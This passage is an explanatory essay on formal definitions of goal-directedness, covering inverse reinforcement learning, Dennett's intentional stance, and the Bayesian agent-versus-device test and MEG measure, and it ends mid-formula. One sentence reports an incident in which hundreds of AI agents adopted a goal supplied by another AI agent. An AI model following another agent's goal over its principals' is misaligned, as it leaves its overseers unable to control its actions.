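# Defining goal-directedness with probabilistic models of agents, without a full utility function

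## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

A system is goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour is well described as pursuing some goal. People routinely attribute goals to dogs, infants and chess programs, and philosophers disagree about what makes these attributions true. Goal-directedness also matters in practice to AI researchers. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call it a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI.

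One group of proposals treats "this system has a goal" as a probabilistic hypothesis about behaviour. We work out what behaviour to expect if the hypothesis is true, then compare that with what the system does. This seems not to require a complete account of everything the system values, which nobody can write down for a mouse, let alone for a person or a large neural network. Whether we can really do without such an account depends a good deal on what "complete" means, and on some machinery that a small example can introduce.

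### A mouse in a grid

A mouse starts on the bottom-left square of a three-by-three floor, and a piece of cheese lies on the top-right square. The mouse's current square is the *state*. At each step the mouse takes one of four *actions*, up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Here the outcome is certain, but on a slippery floor "up" might work nine times in ten. The setup is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the mouse got there.

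An MDP also has a *reward function*, a rule that attaches a number to each state or step. Here the mouse receives 1 on reaching the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 everywhere else. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used the same scheme in their own grid world. The last ingredient is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive, so that a walk is worth

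r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the quickest route to the cheese takes four moves and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. A route with a detour takes six moves and is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Without discounting, both routes would be worth the same, and the mouse's behaviour would count as optimal however long it took to reach the cheese.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A computer can find the best policy by calculating the value of each action recursively. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to, assuming the best choices from there on. From the start square, "up" and "right" tie at 0.729 because both lie on a shortest route. "Left" and "down" run into walls and waste a step, so they have a value of 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. Reinforcement learning ordinarily goes from a reward function to a good policy in this way,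 whereas inferring a goal means going from behaviour back to a reward function.

### Why every system maximises something

A *full utility function* gives a value to every possible outcome or history, including those that nobody will ever observe. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines it on trajectories, which are complete records of states, observations and actions from the first step to the last. The cheese reward yields such a function, since one can add up the discounted rewards along any history. But a utility function need not come from rewards on squares. A mouse with ten moves has 4¹⁰ possible sequences of actions, just over a million, and a utility function may give each an unrelated number, whereas the reward function needed only nine numbers.

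The utility maximiser became the standard model of an agent largely because of results now known as coherence theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (its preferences don't form cycles), continuity (sufficiently small changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference) and independence (mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which one the agent prefers). Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from choices alone.

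The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay to trade round the circle and end up poorer. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the theorems people cite for this argument proves its conclusion. They prove that certain preferences have a certain mathematical representation, but not that an agent without one must pursue a dominated strategy, one that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. This reading of the theorems seems right, though the objection bears mostly on whether capable agents will become maximisers. Defining goal-directedness as maximising a utility function has a different problem, because that condition is far too easy to satisfy.

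Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction. Take any policy that settles on one action after each history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step, and any policy that ever departs from it collects less, so it maximises U whatever it was. (If the policy chooses randomly, U can give 1 to every action it has some chance of taking. The policy still maximises U, though others may tie with it.) Suppose the mouse ignores the cheese and runs in circles forever (up, right, down, left). Some utility function gives this behaviour 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest total possible. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Both maximise a utility function, but it would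 be odd to say that either has a goal.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about a single observed history, which some utility function will always rate above every other. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* criticises Shah's conclusion but accepts the argument as technically sound, objecting only that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Levine describes one such connection: competition may weed out exploitable agents, and reinforcement learning scores an AI system's actions against an explicit objective. These are reasons to expect goal-directed systems in practice, but they don't make "it maximises some utility function" informative about a particular system.

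The trivial function predicts the behaviour perfectly, but only by copying it, since nobody can write the function down without already knowing the policy. A constant reward has the opposite problem. Martin points out in a lecture on inferring rewards that it explains any policy, because every action is optimal when there is nothing to gain or lose. It can be written down without knowing anything about the behaviour, but it predicts nothing about it.

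MacDermott and colleagues observe that every proposal for measuring goal-directedness needs a way to exclude the copying function. They do this by letting the utility function depend on states of the world but not on the system's own actions. The circling mouse, which visits four squares A, B, C and D in that order, shows why this helps. At A it moves to B when it could have moved to D, so for circling to be the uniquely best policy, arriving at B must be worth more than arriving at D. At C it moves to D when it could have gone back to B, so arriving at D must also be worth more than arriving at B. No assignment of values to the squares can satisfy both conditions. A reward on squares can make circling one of several equally good policies, but then it doesn't predict circling over the others. The restriction fails if the state records the mouse's last move, because a function of the state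 can then copy the actions.

The other remedy MacDermott and colleagues mention is to penalise complicated utility functions. Shah's post similarly remarks that a utility function that a system represents explicitly must be relatively simple, and that simple functions seem particularly likely to produce behaviour that people would call goal-directed.

### The intentional stance

The idea that prediction should decide whether a system has goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. To do this is to take the *intentional stance*, where "intentional" refers to beliefs and desires in general and not only to doing things on purpose. In words that Orseau and colleagues quote, it means treating a thing "as if it were a rational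 agent". The alternative they set against it is the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. (Dennett has a third, the design stance, which they leave aside.)

Orseau and colleagues retell an example from Dennett that shows how to choose between stances. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing, because one would still have to explain why it takes that path and not another.

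A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

A game-playing program can be easier to predict from its goal than from its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "It wants to win at Go" is very short and helps an observer predict a great deal about its moves. Yet the network is entirely reactive, taking in a position and returning a move. So if predictive convenience is the test, the intentional stance can be the better one even where nothing inside the system looks like deliberation.

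In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives an intentional explanation of a thermostat's behaviour: it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. He contrasts this with cases like an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. There, a goal description contributes something by showing what the behaviours have in common, which a physiological account would be unlikely to reveal. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a goal description has very little to unify. Levine proposes a rougher test, wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner. Whenever the room cools below 65 degrees, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder still. The mechanical rule predicts this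 correctly, but "it wants 65 degrees" does not.

Dennett knew that this leaves open what kind of fact a goal is. His later essay *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is like whether they have a certain virus, an objective internal fact that observers can guess with more or less accuracy. On the other, it is more like whether the person has style. The probabilistic proposals mostly don't need to settle this question, because people who hold either view can agree on which description predicts better.

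The stance is hard to avoid with present-day AI. Levine notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also cites the July 2026 hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal supplied by another AI agent, not by a human.

### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Turning "predicts better" into a number requires hypotheses that assign probabilities to behaviour. Let H be a hypothesis and D the observed behaviour. The *prior* P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the behaviour. The *likelihood* P(D | H) is the probability of the behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis afterwards:

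P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(D) is the sum of the numerator over all the hypotheses being considered, so that the posteriors add up to 1. A hypothesis becomes more probable when it assigns the behaviour a higher probability than the other hypotheses do.

"The mouse wants the cheese" gives behaviour a probability only when combined with a *behavioural model*, an assumption about which policy an agent with a given reward function follows. The simplest model is perfect optimisation, but under it a single wrong turn would reduce the likelihood to zero. Orseau and colleagues instead assume that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly among any ties, and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining actions.

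Suppose there is a bowl of water on the top-left square of the mouse's grid and ε is 0.1. The mouse may be heading for the cheese, heading for the water, or moving without a goal, in which case it takes each direction with probability ¼. The no-goal hypothesis has a prior of ½, and the other two have priors of ¼ each. If the mouse goes up, right, right and up, it arrives at the cheese. On each of the first three moves, a cheese-seeker has two equally good options, so each move has probability 0.45. The last move is the only good option and has probability 0.9. The likelihood of this walk under the cheese hypothesis is therefore 0.45³ × 0.9, or about 0.082. The table compares this walk with a second one, in which the mouse moves up and down repeatedly and reaches neither goal.

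| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of up, right, right, up | Posterior | Likelihood of up, down, up, down | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the cheese | 25% | 0.0820 | 90.6% | 0.0005 | 5.5% |
| Heading for the water | 25% | 0.0007 | 0.7% | 0.0009 | 9.8% |
| No goal, random moves | 50% | 0.0039 | 8.6% | 0.0039 | 84.7% |

The top two rows alone are a small example of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The investigator starts with an MDP that lacks a reward function and a policy or a sample of its behaviour, then looks for rewards that would account for that behaviour. Part of the appeal, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that nobody has to specify the reward function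 by hand. The answer is never unique, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of them for a given policy, and it always includes the constant ones. It also includes rescaled versions of every member, and versions altered by potential shaping, which changes the rewards but leaves the best policy the same in every state.

IRL infers which goal a system has, assuming that it has one. Without the bottom row of the table, the posterior probability that the shuttling mouse wants water is 64%, but with that row included, the probability that it wants anything at all is only about 15%. Orseau and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work, which could be used to infer a person's intentions from their actions but not to determine whether a system was an agent. MacDermott and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between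 finding which goal a system is optimising, as IRL does, and asking to what extent it can be seen as optimising a goal.

Inferring a goal from behaviour depends heavily on which alternatives the goal hypotheses are compared with. Random motion is a weak alternative. A *device* is a system described directly by how its outputs follow from its inputs. A device with the rule "alternate up and down" would give the second walk a likelihood of 1. The agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues therefore compares the goals with a large set of devices.

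### Three senses of "without a full utility function"

The proposals do without a full utility function in different senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Often the investigator doesn't know the utility function but can specify a class that contains it. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone might suspect of trying to influence users' preferences, without a clear idea in what way. Their method considers every function in the class and uses the score of the one that predicts the behaviour best. In one of their simpler problems, where all that matters is whether a mouse gets the cheese, the class has only three effectively different functions, because shifting or rescaling a function changes nothing. The mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. The method still uses a complete utility function over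 the chosen variables, but the investigator doesn't have to specify it in advance.

Orseau and colleagues compute the probability of the behaviour under each candidate goal and use the weighted average as the likelihood of the hypothesis "agent", so they don't have to commit to any one function. We can then be fairly confident that a system has a goal without knowing which one. Suppose the mouse starts from the middle of the bottom row and moves up twice. Cheese and water explain this equally well, but the probability that the mouse has one goal or the other rises from 50% to 76%. A method that searches through many functions and reports only the best score gives a similar result, since it also leaves the goal unspecified.

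The third sense concerns the content of the goal. A *sparse reward* is a reward function that is zero or nearly zero in all but a few states or steps. It can partly or approximately describe a system's goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) on Ng and Russell's method show one way to find such a reward. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for the size of the rewards, which favours explaining the behaviour with as few nonzero rewards as possible. The cheese reward is sparse, with a 1 on one square and zeros on the other eight.

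This reward function is mathematically complete, though, because zero is a value like any other. A zero can mean either that the mouse does not care about the square or that nobody has said whether it cares. Both readings lead to the same predictions on the bare grid, but their predictions differ when a cat is asleep on the middle square. If the zeros mean indifference, the mouse should walk over the cat as readily as around it, whereas if they mean that the description is unfinished, it makes no prediction about the cat.

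## Agenthood as a posterior probability

Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as pursuing goals with describing it as a device, and express the result as a single number, the probability that the system is an agent. This probability depends on what the observer already knows and expects, so they call their definition relative. Most of their method comes from two earlier lines of work, one in machine learning and one in psychology.

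### Inferring which goal

Ng and Russell's algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning return a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead infer a probability distribution over reward functions, because behaviour rarely provides enough information to identify just one. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states, and the reward could plausibly lie at any of the three.

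Their behavioural model is a *soft-optimal policy*, which favours better actions with a probability that rises exponentially in their value:

P(action a in state s | reward function R) ∝ exp(α × value of a in s under R)

The number α is the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The expert chooses at random when α = 0, and the best action becomes nearly certain as α grows. For the mouse on its starting square, "up" has a value of 0.729 and "down" has a value of 0.656, so with α = 10 the mouse is about twice as likely to go up as down. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer under this model, whereas a fixed error rate ε makes all mistakes equally common.

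Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior over reward functions, and the algorithm approximates the posterior by sampling. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that were good but not perfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm.

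As in other IRL methods, the hypotheses don't include the possibility that the system has no goal. The posterior probabilities of the reward functions add up to 1 whatever the data, so the algorithm would return a distribution over reward functions even for a falling stone.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. Participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. In one experiment, the animation paused and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's judgements and the predictions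 of four models, corrected for overfitting.

| Model | Judging during the path | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule that uses only the dot's latest move does surprisingly well, because on most paths every model gives much the same answer. The informative trials are those where the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it. Its latest moves then fitted two goals equally well, so the rule could not distinguish between them. People rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, because a dot heading for the less likely goal would have used the gap.

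No model of goals was best throughout, so Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in an experiment. In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements. This method compares whole classes of goals by their total likelihood, and it could easily be extended to include a class with no goals.

They didn't take that step in the experiments. They told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, so the participants never considered that a dot might have no goal, and the models didn't include that possibility either. In their discussion, they sketch the extension as a two-level model. The upper level selects between intentional, inanimate, and animate but unintentional motion, and the lower level selects a specific explanation of that type.

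### Building the test

Orseau and colleagues worked out a test of this kind. It uses *mixtures*, which are weighted averages of the probabilities that several hypotheses give to the same data. For devices the mixture is

M_d(D) = Σ w_d × P(D | d)

where D is the sequence of outputs given the inputs, d ranges over the devices under consideration, and the weights w_d are prior probabilities that add up to 1. A device can be any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next output.

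The agent mixture has one term for each candidate goal u. To calculate it, the observer solves the MDP for that goal and finds the best actions at every step. Suppose the behaviour lasts T steps, on T₊ of which the system takes a best action for u and on T₋ of which it doesn't. An agent with error rate ε then produces the behaviour with probability

K × (1 − ε)^T₊ × ε^T₋

The factor K divides by the number of best actions at each good step and by the number of other actions at each bad step.

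Nobody knows the error rate in advance, and the choice matters a good deal, since a low ε makes any detour look impossible and a high one makes a perfect route look like luck. Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing by averaging over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The integral has a simple solution:

P(D | u) = K × T₊! × T₋! / (T + 1)!

The mouse went up, right, right and up to the cheese. Three of these steps had two best actions, so K is 1/8. The rest of the formula gives 4!/5! = 1/5, so the likelihood is 0.025. This is lower than the 0.082 we got with ε fixed at 0.1, because we no longer assume we know beforehand how careful the mouse would be.

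Averaging over goals gives M_g(D) = Σ w_u × P(D | u). If agents and devices start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(agent | D) = M_g(D) / (M_g(D) + M_d(D))

### A six-step example

Suppose the mouse is in a maze with four possible goals, each with weight ¼. It takes six steps towards the cheese, and at every step exactly one of the four actions is best. K is then 1 and the likelihood under the cheese goal is 6!/7! = 1/7, so the cheese contributes 1/28 to the agent mixture. Goals that lie in other directions add very little. For example, a goal for which all six moves were wrong contributes about 0.00005.

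As the alternative, take a device that sees only one context, meaning that its situation always looks the same to it. Such a device has some fixed probability for each of the four actions. If every combination of probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the device mixture is

M_d(D) = 3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (T + 3)!

where the n's count how often each action occurs. On a straight path, all six actions are the same and the formula gives 1/84. The posterior for "agent" is therefore (1/28) / (1/28 + 1/84) = 0.75.

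Predicting one step at a time gives the same numbers. Under the agent hypothesis, the best action has probability 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 6/7, because each good move makes a low error rate more credible. Under the device hypothesis, the repeated action starts at 1/4, then rises to 2/5, 3/6 and finally 6/9. The goal determines the best action from the start, whereas the device's habits have to be learned from the data.

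If the path bends so that the mouse needs two different actions three times each, the agent likelihood stays at about 1/28, but the device likelihood falls to 3! × 3! × 3! / 9! = 1/1680. This drop alone raises the posterior for "agent" to 0.98.

A mistake lowers the posterior probability that the mouse is an agent. Suppose the mouse walks down a corridor and bumps into the side wall on one of its six moves. The agent and device likelihoods are then both about 1/504, and the posterior falls to 0.5.

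A goal can also predict behaviour better than a mechanism that could reproduce it exactly. A table that lists a move for every square can describe any route, but on a direct route each square is new, so an observer who doesn't know the entries can give each move only a probability of ¼. Over six moves that comes to 1/4096, well below the goal's 1/28. The goal predicts what the mouse will do even on squares where nobody has seen it before. This is probably the best argument for treating goals as more than a figure of speech, and it also applies to AlphaGo's policy network, whose next move in a new position is hard to guess from its past moves alone.

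### How good a device must the goal beat?

Letting the device sense more weakens the evidence for an agent. Suppose the floor is dark wherever the bent path goes right and light wherever it goes up. A device that can sense the floor's shade takes the same action three times in each of two contexts, so its likelihood is (1/20)² = 1/400. The posterior for "agent" falls from 0.98 to 0.93.

The prior over devices matters just as much. By the formulas above, a stone that falls twenty squares down a narrow shaft towards one of the four goals has a probability of about 95% of being an agent, which is clearly wrong for Dennett's stone. The probability is so high because the device model has three unknown parameters (four probabilities that must add up to 1), while the agent model has only one, the error rate. If the devices are instead four simple rules, "always go up" and so on, each with an unknown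 error rate, the device likelihood equals the agent's and the posterior is 50%.

An observer could therefore get almost any answer by choosing weak devices or poor priors. For an ideal observer, Orseau and colleagues propose considering every device that a computer program can simulate. Each program gets the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so a ten-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand. This is a version of the *Solomonoff prior*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines the standard form as the probability that a universal machine, one that can run any program, prints a given string when its input is a series of coin flips.

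The advantage of the mixture is that a goal-based explanation can't win merely because the observer overlooked an obvious mechanism. If a program of length ℓ predicts the system well, the mixture gives the observations at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that the program gives them, however long the observation goes on.

Unfortunately, a class this large also contains the agents. As Filan and colleagues explain, a universal machine can simulate any other machine once it has read a fixed prefix that describes it. In the same way, a program can take in a description of a goal, plan how to achieve it and output the resulting actions. Orseau and colleagues call this an interpreter for agents. Let its length be c bits. Any goal that takes ℓ bits to describe then has a matching device of about c + ℓ bits that behaves identically, so

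M_d(D) ≥ 2^−c × M_g(D)

and the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. With an unrealistically short interpreter of ten bits, the posterior could never pass 99.9%. A thousand-bit interpreter would make the limit irrelevant in practice, but the evidence for agency would still stop accumulating at some point, even if the system pursued its goal flawlessly forever. What remains is the length of the planning program, which is how much an observer saves by having the idea of planning already built in.

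A goal can also be written to reproduce a device's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues let utility depend on the whole history, including the system's own actions, so their most general class of utility functions contains Shah's copying function, which takes roughly as many bits to write down as the device it copies. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a related result for agents that maximise their chance of succeeding at least once. For every deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and believed environment makes that behaviour uniquely optimal. They name the Bayesian approach in Orseau's 2018 paper, which McGregor co-wrote, as one that must overcome this difficulty.

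The theorem rules out a test that asks only whether some goal fits. A Bayesian test also takes into account how probable the goal was beforehand, and a goal like "do exactly this or lose all hope of success" has as long a description as the behaviour's own rule. McGregor and colleagues themselves suspect that such goals would rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation, and they list as a limitation that their framework can't rank one attribution above another. The posterior of Orseau and colleagues provides a ranking, though with universal priors on both sides it depends heavily on the overheads of the chosen programming language. (A simplicity prior also can't by itself separate a goal from the errors made in pursuing it, according to a separate impossibility result.)

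One way to limit imitation is to charge for computing time. A *speed prior* gives less weight to slow programs. In the version that Filan and colleagues introduce, a program of length ℓ that needs t steps to produce the data has the weight

2^−ℓ / t

An interpreter that needs about a million planning steps incurs a penalty of roughly 20 extra bits, while a simple reflex adds few bits. The penalty is larger when a device imitates an agent, and it grows as the behaviour gets longer.

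This can bias the comparison too far toward agents. The agent mixture has no penalty for the computation the observer does to find the best actions, so only devices are penalized for computation, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. As an example of a correction, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ the weight 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, but they don't derive it. The doubling has some precedent, since Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior amounts to 2^−2ℓ / t up to a constant factor. If devices use that prior and goals use the doubled weight, both are penalized equally for length, but still only devices are penalized for time.

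Neither prior gives a practical test. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior. Filan and colleagues prove that their speed prior is computable, but their algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and no algorithm can compute the prior in polynomial time. Orseau and colleagues therefore used much smaller classes in their experiments.

### Six kinds of path

In their grid world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The agent mixture gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. The rewards work as they did for the cheese.

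The devices react to the last action and the type of cell in front of the triangle (wall, empty or one of the four colours). That makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device mixture is the product of one factor per context, each calculated like the single-context formula above, so it also allows for imperfect rules.

Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log likelihood, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigns to the path. Lower is better, and a gap of x between the two mixtures means odds of e^x to 1 in favor of the mixture with the lower value. The last column of the table shows the posterior recalculated from the likelihoods, starting from even odds.

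| Path | Device | Agent | Posterior for "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.9989 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Changing goals, if the model allows it | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same path, if it doesn't | 64.49 | 92.14 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
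| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.078 |

For the wall-following path, the paper prints 17.24 as the negative log posterior for "agent", but its own likelihoods imply 25.46, which makes an agent nearly 4,000 times less probable than the printed figure does. The mismatch for circling is much smaller (19.40 printed, 19.47 implied). Neither mismatch changes which description is more probable.

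The device description succeeds most clearly on circling. Twenty-four steps around a two-by-two square would use four contexts six times each, always with the same action in each context, which gives a likelihood of 1/84⁴, or a negative log likelihood of 17.7. The reported figure is close to that. The agent mixture does worse than guessing each move at random, which would score 34.7 over 25 steps.

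The direct route favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. An observer who started with only a 1% probability of "agent" would still finish at just over 90%.

The shortest route to the blue balloon takes 36 steps, and the triangle took 66. The triangle still counts as an agent, with a higher posterior probability than on the direct route, even though it was much less efficient. This is reasonable because a long path offers more evidence than a short one. The posterior measures how sure the observer should be that the system is pursuing some goal, but it is a poor measure of how well or how strongly the system pursues it.

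The two-way test gives random behaviour a 92% probability of being a device. This is misleading, because guessing each of the 100 moves at random scores 138.6, which is better than either mixture. If "moves at random" were a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two, its posterior would be about 95%, with 5% for devices and less than half a percent for agents. The likelihoods show that both descriptions are poor, but the result of the two-way test does not.

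### Allowing the goal to change

The largest difference in the table comes from a single path, on which the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before arriving. An observer who assumes a fixed goal should be almost certain that the triangle is a device, whereas one who allows for a change of goal should be even more certain that it is an agent.

Baker and colleagues had found that people readily infer that an agent has changed its goal, and Orseau and colleagues modelled such changes with a technique from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) used the technique to predict strings of bits when the best predictor may differ from one stretch to the next. In the grid world, an agent keeps its current goal after step t with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a goal afresh. The probability of a new draw therefore falls from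 ½ after the first step to 1/100 after the ninety-ninth.

A system that never changes its goal pays little for this flexibility. The probability of no switch over t steps is at least

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

so the negative log likelihood rises by at most ln(t + 1), or about 4 after 60 steps. Changes of goal cost more. With the closely related switching rule that Veness and colleagues analyse, describing a sequence of n steps with m switches among N options takes at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits. For four goals, 64 steps and one switch the bound is 16 bits, equivalent to 11 on the scale of the table. Allowing the change improved the agent's score by 62.

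Without that penalty, the agent hypothesis could explain any path as purposeful by letting the goal change at every step. Baker and colleagues blamed this sort of looseness for their changing-goal model's poor predictions of new routes. Orseau and colleagues report that the switching and fixed-goal models gave similar results on their other paths, so allowing the goal to switch doesn't seem to have made the circling triangle count as an agent.

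### What four balloons can show

The experiments support the claim that one formula can distinguish a system heading for a target from one following a simple reflex, when the observer knows the map and has a short list of likely targets. In these experiments, the formula needed no tuned error rate and tolerated detours and changes of mind. The likelihoods mostly differ so much that the even prior hardly matters. However, the experiments are demonstrations in which the experimenter can steer the triangle, and the paper reports only one path of each kind, so it gives no rate of correct classification. Orseau and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

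A low posterior for "agent" means only that the system probably isn't seeking any of the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues argue that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the wall-following triangle's path without any intention, although one might be tempted to say that it "wants to avoid walls". They may well be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because avoiding walls was not among the goals. The goals also left out patrolling a corridor, keeping away from the red balloon and heading for an unmarked square.

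Adding those goals could weaken the case for an agent. MacDermott and colleagues use a Solomonoff prior over utility functions in their general theory, but in the experiments the right balloon started with a weight of ¼. Suppose the list grew to N equally likely goals and none of the additions explained the direct route to the magenta balloon. The agent likelihood would shrink in proportion to 1/N, and the device likelihood would exceed it once N passed about 3,800. A list can easily get that long, since choosing which of just twelve squares carry a reward already gives 4,096 possible goals. Many of these might explain the route too, which would soften the effect, but the original result was clearly strong partly because the list was short and contained the right answer.

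The four goals are also very simple, each a sparse reward at a single location, and the calculation assumes that the agent knows the whole map. The general theory allows an agent to have mistaken beliefs and learn from experience, but in these experiments a triangle that took a longer route because it didn't know about a shortcut would be assigned a higher error rate.

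## Goal-directedness as predictive accuracy

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), after the maximum entropy principle, which they use to turn a goal into predictions. Unlike a Bayesian test, which computes a posterior probability, MEG requires no prior over goals and no list of devices, so it is simpler but also easier to satisfy.

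### A diagram of the mouse's choice

MacDermott and colleagues start from a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows into it. The network also represents interventions. If someone moves the cheese by hand, the rule for the cheese's position no longer applies, but the other rules still do.

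The main example is simpler than the three-by-three grid. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese, and it goes left or right. The network has three variables: the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. Arrows run from S to D, because the mouse responds to the cheese's position, and from S and D to T.

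No variable in this network represents a goal. To test whether the mouse has one, the investigator marks D as a decision and adds a utility variable that depends on T, which turns the network into a *causal influence diagram*. *Agent Incentives* (2021), the source of this kind of diagram, shows that it must reflect the full causal structure of the environment to identify an agent's incentives correctly. Nobody observes the utility variable. It is part of the hypothesis about the mouse, in keeping with Dennett's intentional stance.

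### The most random policy that does equally well

MacDermott and colleagues derive their behavioural model from the physicist Edwin Jaynes's *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is ln 2 (about 0.69) for a choice between two equally likely options and 0 for a certain choice. Picking the most uncertain distribution avoids assumptions that the constraints don't support.

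Here the constraint is a level of expected utility. For each level that some policy can attain, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policy that attains it. This gives a family of policies that runs from the worst possible performance, through random behaviour, to the best. The family covers every level of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. The score comes from whichever member of the family best predicts the system's actual policy π:

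MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log 1/N ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, N is the number of available actions, and the expectation E_π averages over what happens when the system itself acts. The second logarithm is the score of an observer who guesses at random.

Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The members of the family are soft-optimal policies, with

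P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

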